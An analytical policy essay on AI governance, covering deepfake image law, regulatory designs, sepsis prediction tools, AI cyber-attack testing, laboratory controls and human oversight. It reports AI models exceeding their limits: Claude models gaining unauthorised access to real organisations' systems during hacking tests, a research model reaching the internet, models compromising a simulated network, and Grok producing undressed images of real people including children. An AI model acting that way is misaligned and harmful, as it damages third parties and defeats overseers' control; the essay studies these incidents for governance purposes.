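Fingerprints help only with images that somebody has already reported. A newly generated fake has no fingerprint, so the duty in the model-outputs row matters more for new images, but that duty is voluntary.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed that weakness. Around the turn of 2026, it was generating images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed at users' request, according to the technology news site Techdirt. Musk eventually said that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences". Police have arrested several people, in some cases after reports from his social network, X. Some people have sued xAI, arguing that it should be liable for the images, and xAI has sued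 a user. xAI is not among the six organisations that Mulligan, Marda and Wang name as having made the 2024 promises.

The users deserve blame, but the method would assign the main task to the company because it could change what Grok produces for everyone at once. The case also complicates the table because Musk's companies ran both the model and a platform where its images appeared, whereas separate firms might have checked each other.

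### The TAKE IT DOWN Act in late 2026

The Act's criminal ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Platforms had a year to prepare for the Act's other main part. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to offer people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request.

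The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the platforms' duties. On the day the duties took effect, it announced that it had opened a website for complaints and that its chairman had written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 of them could owe about $5.3 million. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

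The design uses the competencies sensibly, because a victim doesn't need a court ruling or a positive result from a deepfake detector before the platform acts. But the 48 hours begin only when she makes a request, so the law does little for someone who doesn't know that the image exists. An altered copy may not count as identical, and she would then have to make another request. The short deadline also gives platforms a reason to remove images before checking them, so they will probably remove some lawful ones.

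The Act fits badly with "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In May the FTC warned twelve of them that they had no process for removal requests, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC said it had reason to believe that each was a "covered platform", which Orrick describes as a service that provides a forum for content from users. A tool that makes a picture and gives it only to the customer who ordered it may not be a forum. Even if the FTC is right, a covered platform's duties would require each site to offer a removal form but would not require it to stop making the pictures.

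Minnesota has tried to close that gap by prohibiting nudification technology itself. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as a violation of free speech. Mike Masnick, who detests the apps, wrote in Techdirt that the statute was "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. In September a judge ruled against xAI. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the judge reasoned that a plaintiff who waits almost three months to sue can't call the harm irreparable. That reasoning doesn't address whether a state may ban the tool. Regulating closest to the source of a harm can be effective, but it may also prohibit many harmless uses.

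### Governance by design

A regulator who requires a model to refuse certain requests is putting a public value into a private product. Mulligan and Bamberger call the deliberate use of technology to embed values or policies "governance-by-design". They think governments often do it badly. Officials fix one problem, such as security, but damage privacy or free expression, and the choice then becomes a technical detail that few voters will see. Mulligan and Bamberger propose four principles to prevent this.

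Designers should put human and public rights first. One system may affect several rights, and their importance varies with the setting. Designers should therefore make their choices between values visible and, where possible, let deployers adjust them.

**Give regulators the right attributes.** They need broad authority, knowledge of their own field and enough technical expertise to understand what a design does.

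**Policymaking should stay public.** People should be able to see that a technical decision is also a political one, and to take part in making it. The US Census Bureau had to make this possible when it adopted differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate figures. The Bureau published sample data from different versions of the technique so that census users could see how each would affect the numbers they relied on.

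**Design with modesty and restraint.** Regulators should intervene at the least intrusive point and avoid fixing values permanently.

The last principle is the hardest to apply. Mulligan and Bamberger's example is a US government review of whether to restrict the publication of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it and remove its limits. The debate had focused on weapons and cyberattacks, but public consultation added scientific research and competition. In July 2024 the review concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that point. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

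Mulligan and Bamberger see this as restraint that preserved flexibility. It did so for developers and researchers, but a government can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, so waiting reduces its later options for any model a company releases in the meantime. Modesty is a good guide when a mistake is reversible, but it could support either waiting or acting when the mistake can't be undone.

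The principles also lead Mulligan and Bamberger to oppose a single AI regulator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed one before the US Senate in May 2023, and four senators asked for a new agency in January 2024. Supporters compared it to the agencies Congress created to regulate food and drugs and communications. Mulligan and Bamberger reply that AI is a component of many industries, not an industry of its own. A benefits regulator already knows what claimants are owed, while an AI agency would have to learn the equivalent for every field.

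They also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator towards private interests. An agency that supervised many industries would be harder to monopolise than one that dealt with only a few very rich companies and heard from them constantly. By May 2025 Altman was asking Congress for a "light touch" federal framework instead. That change suggests that the industry's support for a strong regulator was unreliable, though it doesn't prove that the earlier proposal was an attempt at capture.

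### The use case as the unit of regulation

The Biden administration applied much of this thinking to the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to assess each AI use case, whereas earlier government reviews had usually assessed a technical system.

For AI that affected people's rights, an agency had to:

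- assess the intended purpose, the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data
- test performance in real-world conditions
- consult the communities affected about the design and about ways to reduce risk
- look for discrimination and reduce it
- keep monitoring after deployment, with periodic human review
- tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and give them a human route to contest it
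- offer a human alternative where that was practicable and lawful.

Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their use cases with descriptions in plain language.

A federal benefits agency that bought the fraud score couldn't satisfy these duties with the vendor's accuracy figures. It would have to examine how the score works in combination with its own investigators and suspension rule, and it would then have a good chance of noticing the growing queue.

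This is probably the clearest case of a government turning the sociotechnical idea into an administrative duty. It is also expensive, because each agency has to do its own assessment even when others use the same product, and each assessment needs people who understand both the software and the work. The Biden administration recruited more than 250 people with AI or related skills, which is not many for the whole federal government.

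In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. Mulligan, Marda and Wang emphasise that the new guidance still directs agencies to reduce the risks of particular use cases and still leaves them to test their own systems. The new memorandum combined the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" one. For those uses it kept testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight, public feedback and a way to appeal. It dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer a human alternative.

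So the structure survived without several of the protections that an affected person could use herself. The loss of notice is the most damaging, because a claimant who doesn't know that a score triggered her suspension can still appeal but can't argue that the score was wrong.

Both memoranda also leave each agency to judge its own work. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman's warning that impact assessments can turn into box-ticking and make bad conduct look legitimate. Consulting claimants makes this harder, as long as the agency can't choose only those who agree with it.

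### Hadfield's legal infrastructure

Mulligan and Bamberger want regulators to treat AI as a "normal technology" that existing institutions can shape. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, rejects that description. She accepts that familiar methods worked for narrow software, such as a program that scores loan applications, because officials could see who was using it and why. General-purpose models are different, she argues, because people can use them for almost anything, scientists can't fully explain how they work, and a few private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it can't afford to build one of the most advanced models to find out how training affects it.

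Hadfield concludes that lawmakers should focus less on which rules to write and more on the institutions that could produce good ones. She calls these institutions legal infrastructure and proposes three additions to them.

#### A register of frontier models

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first suggested a national register in July 2023. A developer that wanted to deploy an advanced model in a country would have to tell its government the model's size, how much computing power and data had gone into it, where the data came from, what tests the developer had run and what the developer knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer wouldn't have to pass any test. The information would be confidential because the register is meant to inform officials, not the public.

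A company buying an AI service would also have to check that the model was registered, just as an employer must check that a new recruit has the right to work. This would spread the work of enforcement and reach foreign developers who wanted American customers. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not looked for, officials could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the models. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". A power to halt a product that thousands of businesses rely on is much stronger than a duty to disclose, and legislators would need to specify what evidence justifies using it.

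The 2023 proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, with the expectation that it would move as the technology advanced. The threshold uses size to mark the point where officials stop understanding what is being built. It doesn't mark where danger begins, so a small model can be harmful and remain outside the register, as is probably the case for the models behind nudify websites.

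#### A register of AI agents

An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out, for instance by sending emails and signing contracts. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, proposed asking an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. Suppose the agent orders 10,000 phone cases from a factory and never pays. The factory could sue the person who gave the instruction, but it may have no way to find out who that is.

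The law solved a similar problem for companies long ago. A business has to register an address and name someone who will accept legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would require agents to have a public, lasting identity linked to a person or company that is accountable for them. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, and officials could revoke it if the agent broke the law. When Hadfield wrote, the available agents still needed a person to enter card details for each purchase. Agents have since become far more independent, which makes the factory's problem more pressing.

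Hadfield thinks the law may eventually go further and let agents own property, sue and be sued in their own names. Companies have these powers partly because tracing every transaction back to individual investors would be too costly. But an owner could then give an agent very little money, send it out to take risks, and leave its creditors with nothing. Hadfield notes that such agents would need assets or insurance to meet claims, and the protection would depend on how much the law required.

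#### Competing private regulators

The third and most ambitious proposal, which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a "regulatory market". The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government checks the regulators and can suspend or cancel their licences.

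For hiring software, the government might require that no tool produce a disparate impact that would be unlawful if fully litigated. One licensed regulator might require monthly tests on real applications, while another might develop software that monitors every ranking in real time. A vendor such as Workday would choose between the regulators, which would compete on cost and convenience, but either would lose its licence if its customers' tools kept discriminating.

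The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, and some critics think it now acts like part of government. Hadfield wants competition because nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI well, and she expects investors to pay for research on testing if they can profit from it.

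One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that leniency attracts customers only until the government notices, when the regulator's market share "drops to zero". She also notes that public officials are open to capture through campaign donations, future jobs in industry and lack of expertise. She claims only that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public officials, and perhaps less.

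Her answer is convincing where failures are frequent and measurable. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and compare regulators after a year. Her answer is much less convincing for one of her own examples, that a model should not make it easier to build a biological weapon. Good and bad regulators could both go twenty years without a biological attack, so the government would have to judge their methods instead of their results. That takes technical knowledge, and she made the proposal because governments lack it.

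A small market could also make it hard to suspend a regulator. If only six companies built frontier models and were split evenly among three regulators, suspending one regulator would leave two companies needing a replacement immediately. If one regulator had five of the six as customers, officials might not dare to suspend it. Hadfield recognises that each market must be large enough for competition and that companies must be able to switch regulators easily. Frontier models, which worry her most, may not meet those conditions, though hiring software may.

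### What each design asks of the state

None of these designs lets a government manage without expertise, but they require different kinds of it and create different openings for industry.

| Design | What the government must be able to do | Main costs | Where industry could gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from a harm | Bring many organisations together and judge which is fit for each task | Lasting funds for charities, outside experts and shared databases | Companies choose or pay the outsiders, or persuade officials to define the harm narrowly |
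| Assessing use cases | Employ people in every agency who know both AI and the agency's field | Staff time for each separate use | Vendors supply the evidence, and an agency that wants the product assesses it |
| Registering models | Run a small expert office that can question what developers disclose | Preparing disclosures, and checks by every commercial customer | Developers decide what to emphasise and can hire the office's best staff |
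| Registering agents | Keep a reliable public record that businesses can check as they trade | Identity checks, and perhaps insurance | Large companies shape the technical standard to suit their own agents |
| Licensing private regulators | Set measurable outcomes and detect regulators that fail to meet them | Fees from AI companies, plus government supervision | Regulators compete to be lenient or become too important to suspend |

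A register of models is likely to be the cheapest to start because it sets no standards, and Hadfield thinks it could help government build expertise. Public testing of the most advanced models would cost far more. Mulligan, Marda and Wang cite a study estimating that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for it.

The designs would also detect different failures. An office that read developers' disclosures would learn nothing about the 900 people in the benefits agency's queue, because the software was working as intended. An agency's use-case assessment could find the queue but would not reveal that a laboratory's next model had a dangerous new ability. Neither would help much with a teenager who uses a nudify website to humiliate a classmate, since he is not an organisation with a use case to assess and the model is probably too small to register.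 The table of training data, outputs, hosting and payments is the most useful of these tools in that case.

A government could adopt several of the designs together. Hadfield expects discoveries in a model register to prompt action by other agencies, and Mulligan and Bamberger want those agencies to draw on shared technical knowledge. But skilled staff are scarce, and a specialist who spends the year reading frontier developers' disclosures is not available to the benefits agency. Where a government should send specialists first depends on whether the most important harms begin in the model or in the setting where people use it.

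## Whether harm comes from the model or from its setting

Model-centric governance concentrates on how developers train, test, safeguard and release AI models. Its supporters believe that if a model can do something dangerous, somebody will eventually use it that way, and that only the developer can prevent this for every user at once. Scholars of sociotechnical arrangements expect harm to depend on the setting in which a model is used. The same model could save lives in one hospital and waste nurses' time in another, and a better model might not help the second hospital.

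Researchers can test these predictions by changing either the model or the setting while keeping the other the same, but few studies do this cleanly. The best-known evidence that harm comes from the setting is from hospitals and home care, and much of it is several years old. The clearest evidence that harm comes from the model is a December 2026 test of hacking ability.

### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates from medical records which emergency patients have sepsis or will soon develop it. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) is a study of the model's use at the hospital.

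Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores on a tablet and phoned emergency doctors about high-risk patients, usually without having seen the patients themselves. The doctors were busy, and were more used to giving nurses instructions than to hearing possible diagnoses from them. So the nurses read the patient's chart before calling, learned when a doctor was likely to have a spare minute, and found ways to raise the subject without seeming to give orders. The plan for the tool included none of this work, which Elish and Watkins call repair work because it mended the disruption the tool had caused to the hospital's routines.

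Interviews can show that the tool depended on this work, but not how many patients it helped. Still, a hospital that bought the same model without nurses to do this work would have little reason to expect Duke's results.

### Epic's sepsis score

Epic, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, also sold a model for predicting sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

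| Result | Hospital stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Alerts that were right | 843 | 12% of alerts |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Alerts for sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 | 3% of alerts |

The last row, which matters most to a doctor, shows that staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up. Wong and colleagues also found that if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

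Part of the fault was in the model, although people often cite this study as proof that context decides whether a model works. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the model look accurate in testing, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, but much less useful on a ward, where the doctor wants a warning before prescribing anything. A careful technical audit could have found this without a visit to the hospital. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

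Even a weak score can be useful if someone is responsible for acting on it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of Epic's score in a Cleveland emergency department. For 285 patients, staff saw a warning flag and a pharmacist received a notification. Another 313 patients received usual care. The typical patient in the first group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the second, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

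This trial is close to an ideal test of the setting, because the software was available for both groups and only how people used it differed. But the trial can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the flag's. It also took place in an emergency department, so it doesn't contradict the Michigan results, which covered the whole hospital.

A larger study from 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with a more modern tool. It examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Korom and colleagues report that this result required a tool that fitted the clinicians' work and an active effort to get them to use it. The clinics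 measured how often clinicians left serious warnings unresolved, and had experienced users coach the others. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

### Harm without a model

The American home-care mandate is a clearer case of harm coming from the setting, because the technology contains no trained model. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 told states to require electronic visit verification for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by 2020 for personal care and by 2023 for home health care. For each visit, the system has to record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. States that don't comply risk losing some federal money.

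Congress required electronic visit verification to stop companies from billing for home care visits that never took place. *Electronic Visit Verification* (Mateescu, 2021) describes how the requirement affected aides and their disabled clients. Some systems flagged a trip to the shops as an irregularity because the aide was no longer at the client's address. Aides spent unpaid time correcting records, and a failed clock-in could delay their wages. Some clients stayed at home to avoid trouble.

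The statute required a location. It did not require states to follow people continuously or question every outing, so those effects came from choices that states and vendors made later. A more accurate location sensor would have made some of the problems worse, but a clocking-in app could do little damage outside the programme that required it. The case is therefore good evidence that a setting can cause harm by itself, though we can learn little from it about models that can act on their own.

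### Three models and one network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is about such a model. The institute, part of the British government, tests whether AI models could help attackers. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The institute tested three OpenAI models on the network, with no human helping them.

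| Model | Completed runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Here the setting stayed the same and the model changed, and the result went from no successes to success in every attempt. Progress has also been quick. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete an easier test, which used a small, weakly defended network. That model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's chief executive wrote that he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to hold for "a lot longer".

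The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions are all part of the arrangement around the model. An alert defender, for example, might have noticed something in 15 hours and cut the connection. The test therefore shows that a hazard exists, but not how often it will harm real companies.

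Astra is still a serious hazard. OpenAI had already rated its hacking ability "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Why rules for deployers miss the attacker

Duties on deployers work best when the organisation using the software has a lawful purpose. If 990 of 1,000 similar hospitals adopt a good routine for a sepsis tool, they prevent about 99% of the harm that bad routines would otherwise have caused. When the deployer is an attacker, he won't carry out an impact assessment, and other deployers' good practice doesn't constrain him. His victims have no contract with him or with the provider, so they can't bargain for a better arrangement. Before the attack, only those who control access to the model and those who defend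 the networks can do much.

This is the best argument for model-centric governance, and it doesn't depend on models causing harm by themselves. OpenAI's safeguards have also improved. OpenAI reports that, in a test with requests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 91.5% refusal rate is less protective than it looks. If every attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.915²⁰ chance of getting at least one answer, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer falls far short of a completed attack. But the arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. It also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk and monitors activity across conversations. Somebody has to decide which accounts are higher risk, so the safeguard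 involves more than the model.

### The case against relying on the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the developer often lacks the information it would need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Hacking raises the same problem, because companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and the testers' work looks much like a criminal's. The difference is whether the network's owner gave permission, which is a fact about the setting. A provider could ask for proof of permission, but it would then have to check its customers as well as train its model.

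Safeguards also weaken in ordinary use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Mulligan, Marda and Wang gives the example of people who talk to chatbots about their mental health. Long conversations can reduce the effect of safety training, so testing single questions would miss the danger. Carmakers have to plan for "ordinary abuse", the foreseeable misuse of a car even where the contract or the law forbids it, and the essay argues that AI developers should do the same. It also notes critics' complaint that restrictions on models do little to prevent harm while hindering science, competition and useful products.

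In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever any one company does. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one part. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, "the most neglected component today". For a hospital network, resilience could mean replacing old software, limiting what any one password gives access to, and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

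They wrote three weeks before the institute published its result. That result makes their argument more urgent and does not refute it. If GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-built but unmonitored network for $168, networks need to be either better monitored or better built. Constantin reports that the NCSC drew a similar conclusion and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The same models can also help defenders. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government account of June 2026, DSIT and NCSC describe weekly sessions in which officials used AI to look for flaws in government code. They warn that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". Once officials find a flaw, somebody who maintains the software has to repair it without breaking a public service.

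The weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build. Between April and November, models went from succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a weak network to 12 of 12 on a strong one. A hospital with two computer technicians may need longer than that to replace one old system. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", although they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Restrictions on the model seem most useful for gaining that time, and they are much less useful if nobody uses the time to make repairs.

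### When a test reaches real companies

Some recent accidents depended on both a capable model and a faulty setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

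In its own tests, the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

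Either a model that stayed within its task or a disconnected network would have prevented all nine cases. Disconnecting the network was much easier, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default. But this remedy is mostly limited to the laboratory. Customers buy AI agents partly because the agents can use the internet, so after release, preventing harm depends more on the model's own behaviour.

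The accidents also show that a laboratory can be slow to learn about its own systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of records, and in August 2026 the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. Nancy Leveson would recognise this as missing feedback, because the people in charge of the tests did not know for months what had happened in one of them.

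### Laboratories' own controls

A laboratory that tries to govern a model also ends up governing its own workplace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's controls into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access and after pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

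Part of the trouble was that an alert failed to bring about the expected stop, according to Olivier (2026) in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*. OpenAI responded with a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that connects all the research jobs that generate model output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

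The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the model. If the person on duty spends 20 minutes working out whether an alert is genuine, the model runs for 20 minutes and 35 seconds. A faster switch would not shorten the first 20 minutes, which depend on staffing, training and whether an employee feels free to stop an expensive job at three in the morning. Studies of human reviewers in other fields give reasons to worry about this stage.

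OpenAI also wants safety documentation before it continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". This definition makes the setting part of the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accordingly covers operating practices and the investigation of incidents as well as technical safeguards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

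Someone must also be able to refuse to release a model. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior staff recommended safeguards, company leaders approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. CBS News reported that OpenAI has since held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. This shows that OpenAI can refuse a release, but the people who decide work for the company that would profit from it, and outsiders see only the decisions the company announces.

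### Why METR thought the risk was low

Outside reviewers have partly examined how much these internal arrangements contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of the claims are about the models, including that they probably lack strong hidden abilities, while others are about the company's monitoring and the barriers it puts around the models.

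METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make its models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

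The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing. The review's criticism is therefore easier to trust than its reassurance, since a company has little reason to let a reviewer exaggerate its faults.

METR's finding supports both sides, at different times. In July, what the models could do mattered more than the controls around them, as supporters of model-centric governance would expect. But a judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited holds only until the model improves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. As limited capability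 stops providing reassurance, it will have to come from the monitoring, the halt orders and the people who respond to them.

### Where to intervene

The evidence supports different answers for different hazards. A good sepsis model can fail because of how a hospital uses it, but hospital routines can't stop an outsider from using a different model to attack the hospital. The table shows where intervention is likely to have the most effect on each kind of hazard. Its entries for hospitals and home care are based on experience in real workplaces, while those for attacks are based mainly on simulations and on reasoning about who is able to act.

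| Type of hazard | Example | Where intervention has most effect | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usable tool fits badly into the work | Nobody has time to answer sepsis alerts | The deployer's staffing, training and routines | The provider can't see or change how the ward works |
| The model is unreliable | A sepsis score relies on antibiotics that doctors have already prescribed | The provider's testing, with a local check before use | Good routines can't make up for alerts that are nearly always wrong |
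| The rule behind the tool causes harm | A tracking system penalises disabled people for going out | The legislature or agency that sets the requirement | Better software would enforce the same rule more efficiently |
| Any user could misuse a capability | A model breaks into company networks | The provider's decisions about release and access, and the defences of likely victims | An attacker ignores duties meant for deployers |
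| Dangerous models are already in wide circulation | Thousands of people hold copies that no company can withdraw | Resilience: repairs, monitoring, backups and policing | The provider no longer controls access |
| A model escapes its limits during development | A test connects a model to real companies' systems | The laboratory's containment, monitoring and power to halt the work | The harm can happen before there is any deployer |

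## Whether human oversight makes an arrangement adequate

Human oversight means that a person has the task and the power to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. The employee who has to decide whether to stop an expensive training job exercises it, and so does the recruiter who checks the hospital's shortlist. Legislators who regulate the people around a piece of software most often require human oversight, which seems to keep the machine's speed while leaving a person in charge. But adding a reviewer doesn't always make an arrangement better, because the reviewer can miss the software's mistakes and add new ones.

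### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

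- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may trust its output too readily, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

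The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious enough risk.

The hospital's recruiter could have a relevant degree, a day's training and an override button, and still have only forty seconds for each file. "Necessary support" might include time, but Article 26 doesn't mention it and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. These requirements are not yet in force for hiring software. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

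It may also be hard to show that a reviewer has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer trusted the system too much requires knowing what the right decision was, and people disagree about that whenever the question is one of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

### Green's review of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found three approaches to oversight in these documents.

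| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The GDPR's Article 22 | An official who approves everything is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores as long as they used their own judgement | People tend to override the wrong results |
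| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do little to improve decisions |

His first criticism is that most evidence shows people can't do the oversight expected of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake by overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check, so the AI Act's requirement that reviewers "remain aware" of it may not achieve much.

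A reason to expect this is that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.

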